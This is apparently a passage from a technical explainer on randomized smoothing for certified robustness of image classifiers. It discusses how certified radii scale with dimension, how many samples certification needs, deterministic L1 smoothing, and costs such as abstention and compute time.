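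Several teams asked whether another noise distribution could avoid the factor of $\sqrt{d}$. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that, among distributions that draw each pixel's noise independently, Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on $d$. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that if a distribution guarantees robustness to changes of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel for every base classifier, the mean square of its noise must grow at least in proportion to $d\epsilon^2$ for 99% of the pixels. With Gaussian noise and $p$ = 0.99, guaranteeing robustness to changes of up to 4/255 per pixel on ImageNet takes σ = 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white.

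Yang, Duan and colleagues extended the limit to methods that use a different noise distribution for every image. If a method uses only the probability $p$ and maintains a minimum accuracy, the per-pixel radius it can certify shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$. They suggest collecting more information about the base classifier than $p$, but one existing method that does this takes about 100 times as long. Their theorem is stated for two classes, but it also applies to current multi-class methods, which compare the two most likely classes.

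The accuracy condition in this theorem is stricter than they suggest. It requires that some base classifier can still tell apart any two images at least 1 apart when the noise is added. Two photographs can be that far apart in the L-infinity norm because a single pixel is black in one and white in the other, and an image classifier has no need to distinguish such photographs.

Cohen and colleagues argue that if a network first averages every square of four pixels, doubling the resolution lets it tolerate twice the σ and doubles its L2 radius. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ also doubles, so the per-pixel guarantee would stay the same on larger images, and a small guarantee would remain small. The measured radii grew much less than the resolution did from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, though the tasks differ in more than resolution.

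With Gaussian noise, the upper limit on the L2 radius shrinks with dimension only if σ does. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a limit of $5/\sqrt{d}$ times the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the square roots cancel and the limit is about 5σ.

### Does certification need exponentially many samples?

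Sutton and colleagues object that certifying robustness with random noise may take exponentially more samples as the input dimension grows. Noise rarely triggers the errors that an attacker can find, so a program would have to draw an enormous number of noisy copies of an image to find even one such error.

Smoothing estimates how often the base classifier gives its most common answer, so it does not have to find those errors. A few thousand samples can establish that a probability is above 0.99. The base classifier may have an adversarial example very close to the image, but this harms the vote only if errors are also common among the noisy copies around that example. The guarantee allows for the worst possible arrangement of the remaining 1% of noisy copies.

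The number of samples needed to certify a radius depends on the radius in units of σ, not on the number of pixels. The table gives the smallest number of samples that can certify each radius with 99.9% confidence, assuming the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label.

| Certified L2 radius | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 300 |
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |

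Sutton and colleagues reach such different numbers because they hold the total length of the noise fixed as $d$ grows, whereas smoothing fixes σ for each pixel. With σ fixed, the chance of crossing a flat boundary does not fall with the dimension. Cohen and colleagues also show that voting leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged and that $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is exactly the input's distance from the boundary. Random noise can therefore measure the distance to an adversarial example even in the flat case that Sutton and colleagues analyse, if the noise is large enough.

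A program can compute L1 guarantees without random sampling. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits the range of each pixel at a random point between 0 and 2λ and replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. A change of $|\delta_i|$ affects the result only if the split falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability $|\delta_i|/2\lambda$. Adding these probabilities over the pixels gives the same L1 limit as for uniform noise, even if the splits are not independent. One random number can therefore set the splits for all pixels. For 8-bit images with λ = 0.5, this number has only 255 possible values, so the program can try them all and compute the vote exactly.

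Part of the objection still holds, because the guarantee covers only the classifier that votes over noisy copies of an image. The base classifier may still be easy to attack when it classifies a single image, so the user has to run the vote for every prediction. On one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 copies. A prediction without a certified radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images.

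An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. Just inside the certified radius, the winning class may have barely more than half the probability, so a vote with a limited number of copies cannot reliably identify it. Guaranteeing the winner at least 60% of the vote would reduce the radius in the earlier example from 0.58 to 0.52.

For a per-pixel bound, the exponential cost returns. The required L2 radius is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, and the number of samples grows roughly as

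$$e^{R^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{\epsilon^2 d/2\sigma^2}.$$

With σ fixed at 0.25, certifying a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would take about four trillion noisy copies of each image, and certifying 4/255 on ImageNet would take about $10^{131}$. The base classifier would also have to be correct on virtually every copy. Raising σ to 1 reduces the number of copies for CIFAR-10 to a few hundred at best, but the voted classifier then gets only 47% of clean images right.
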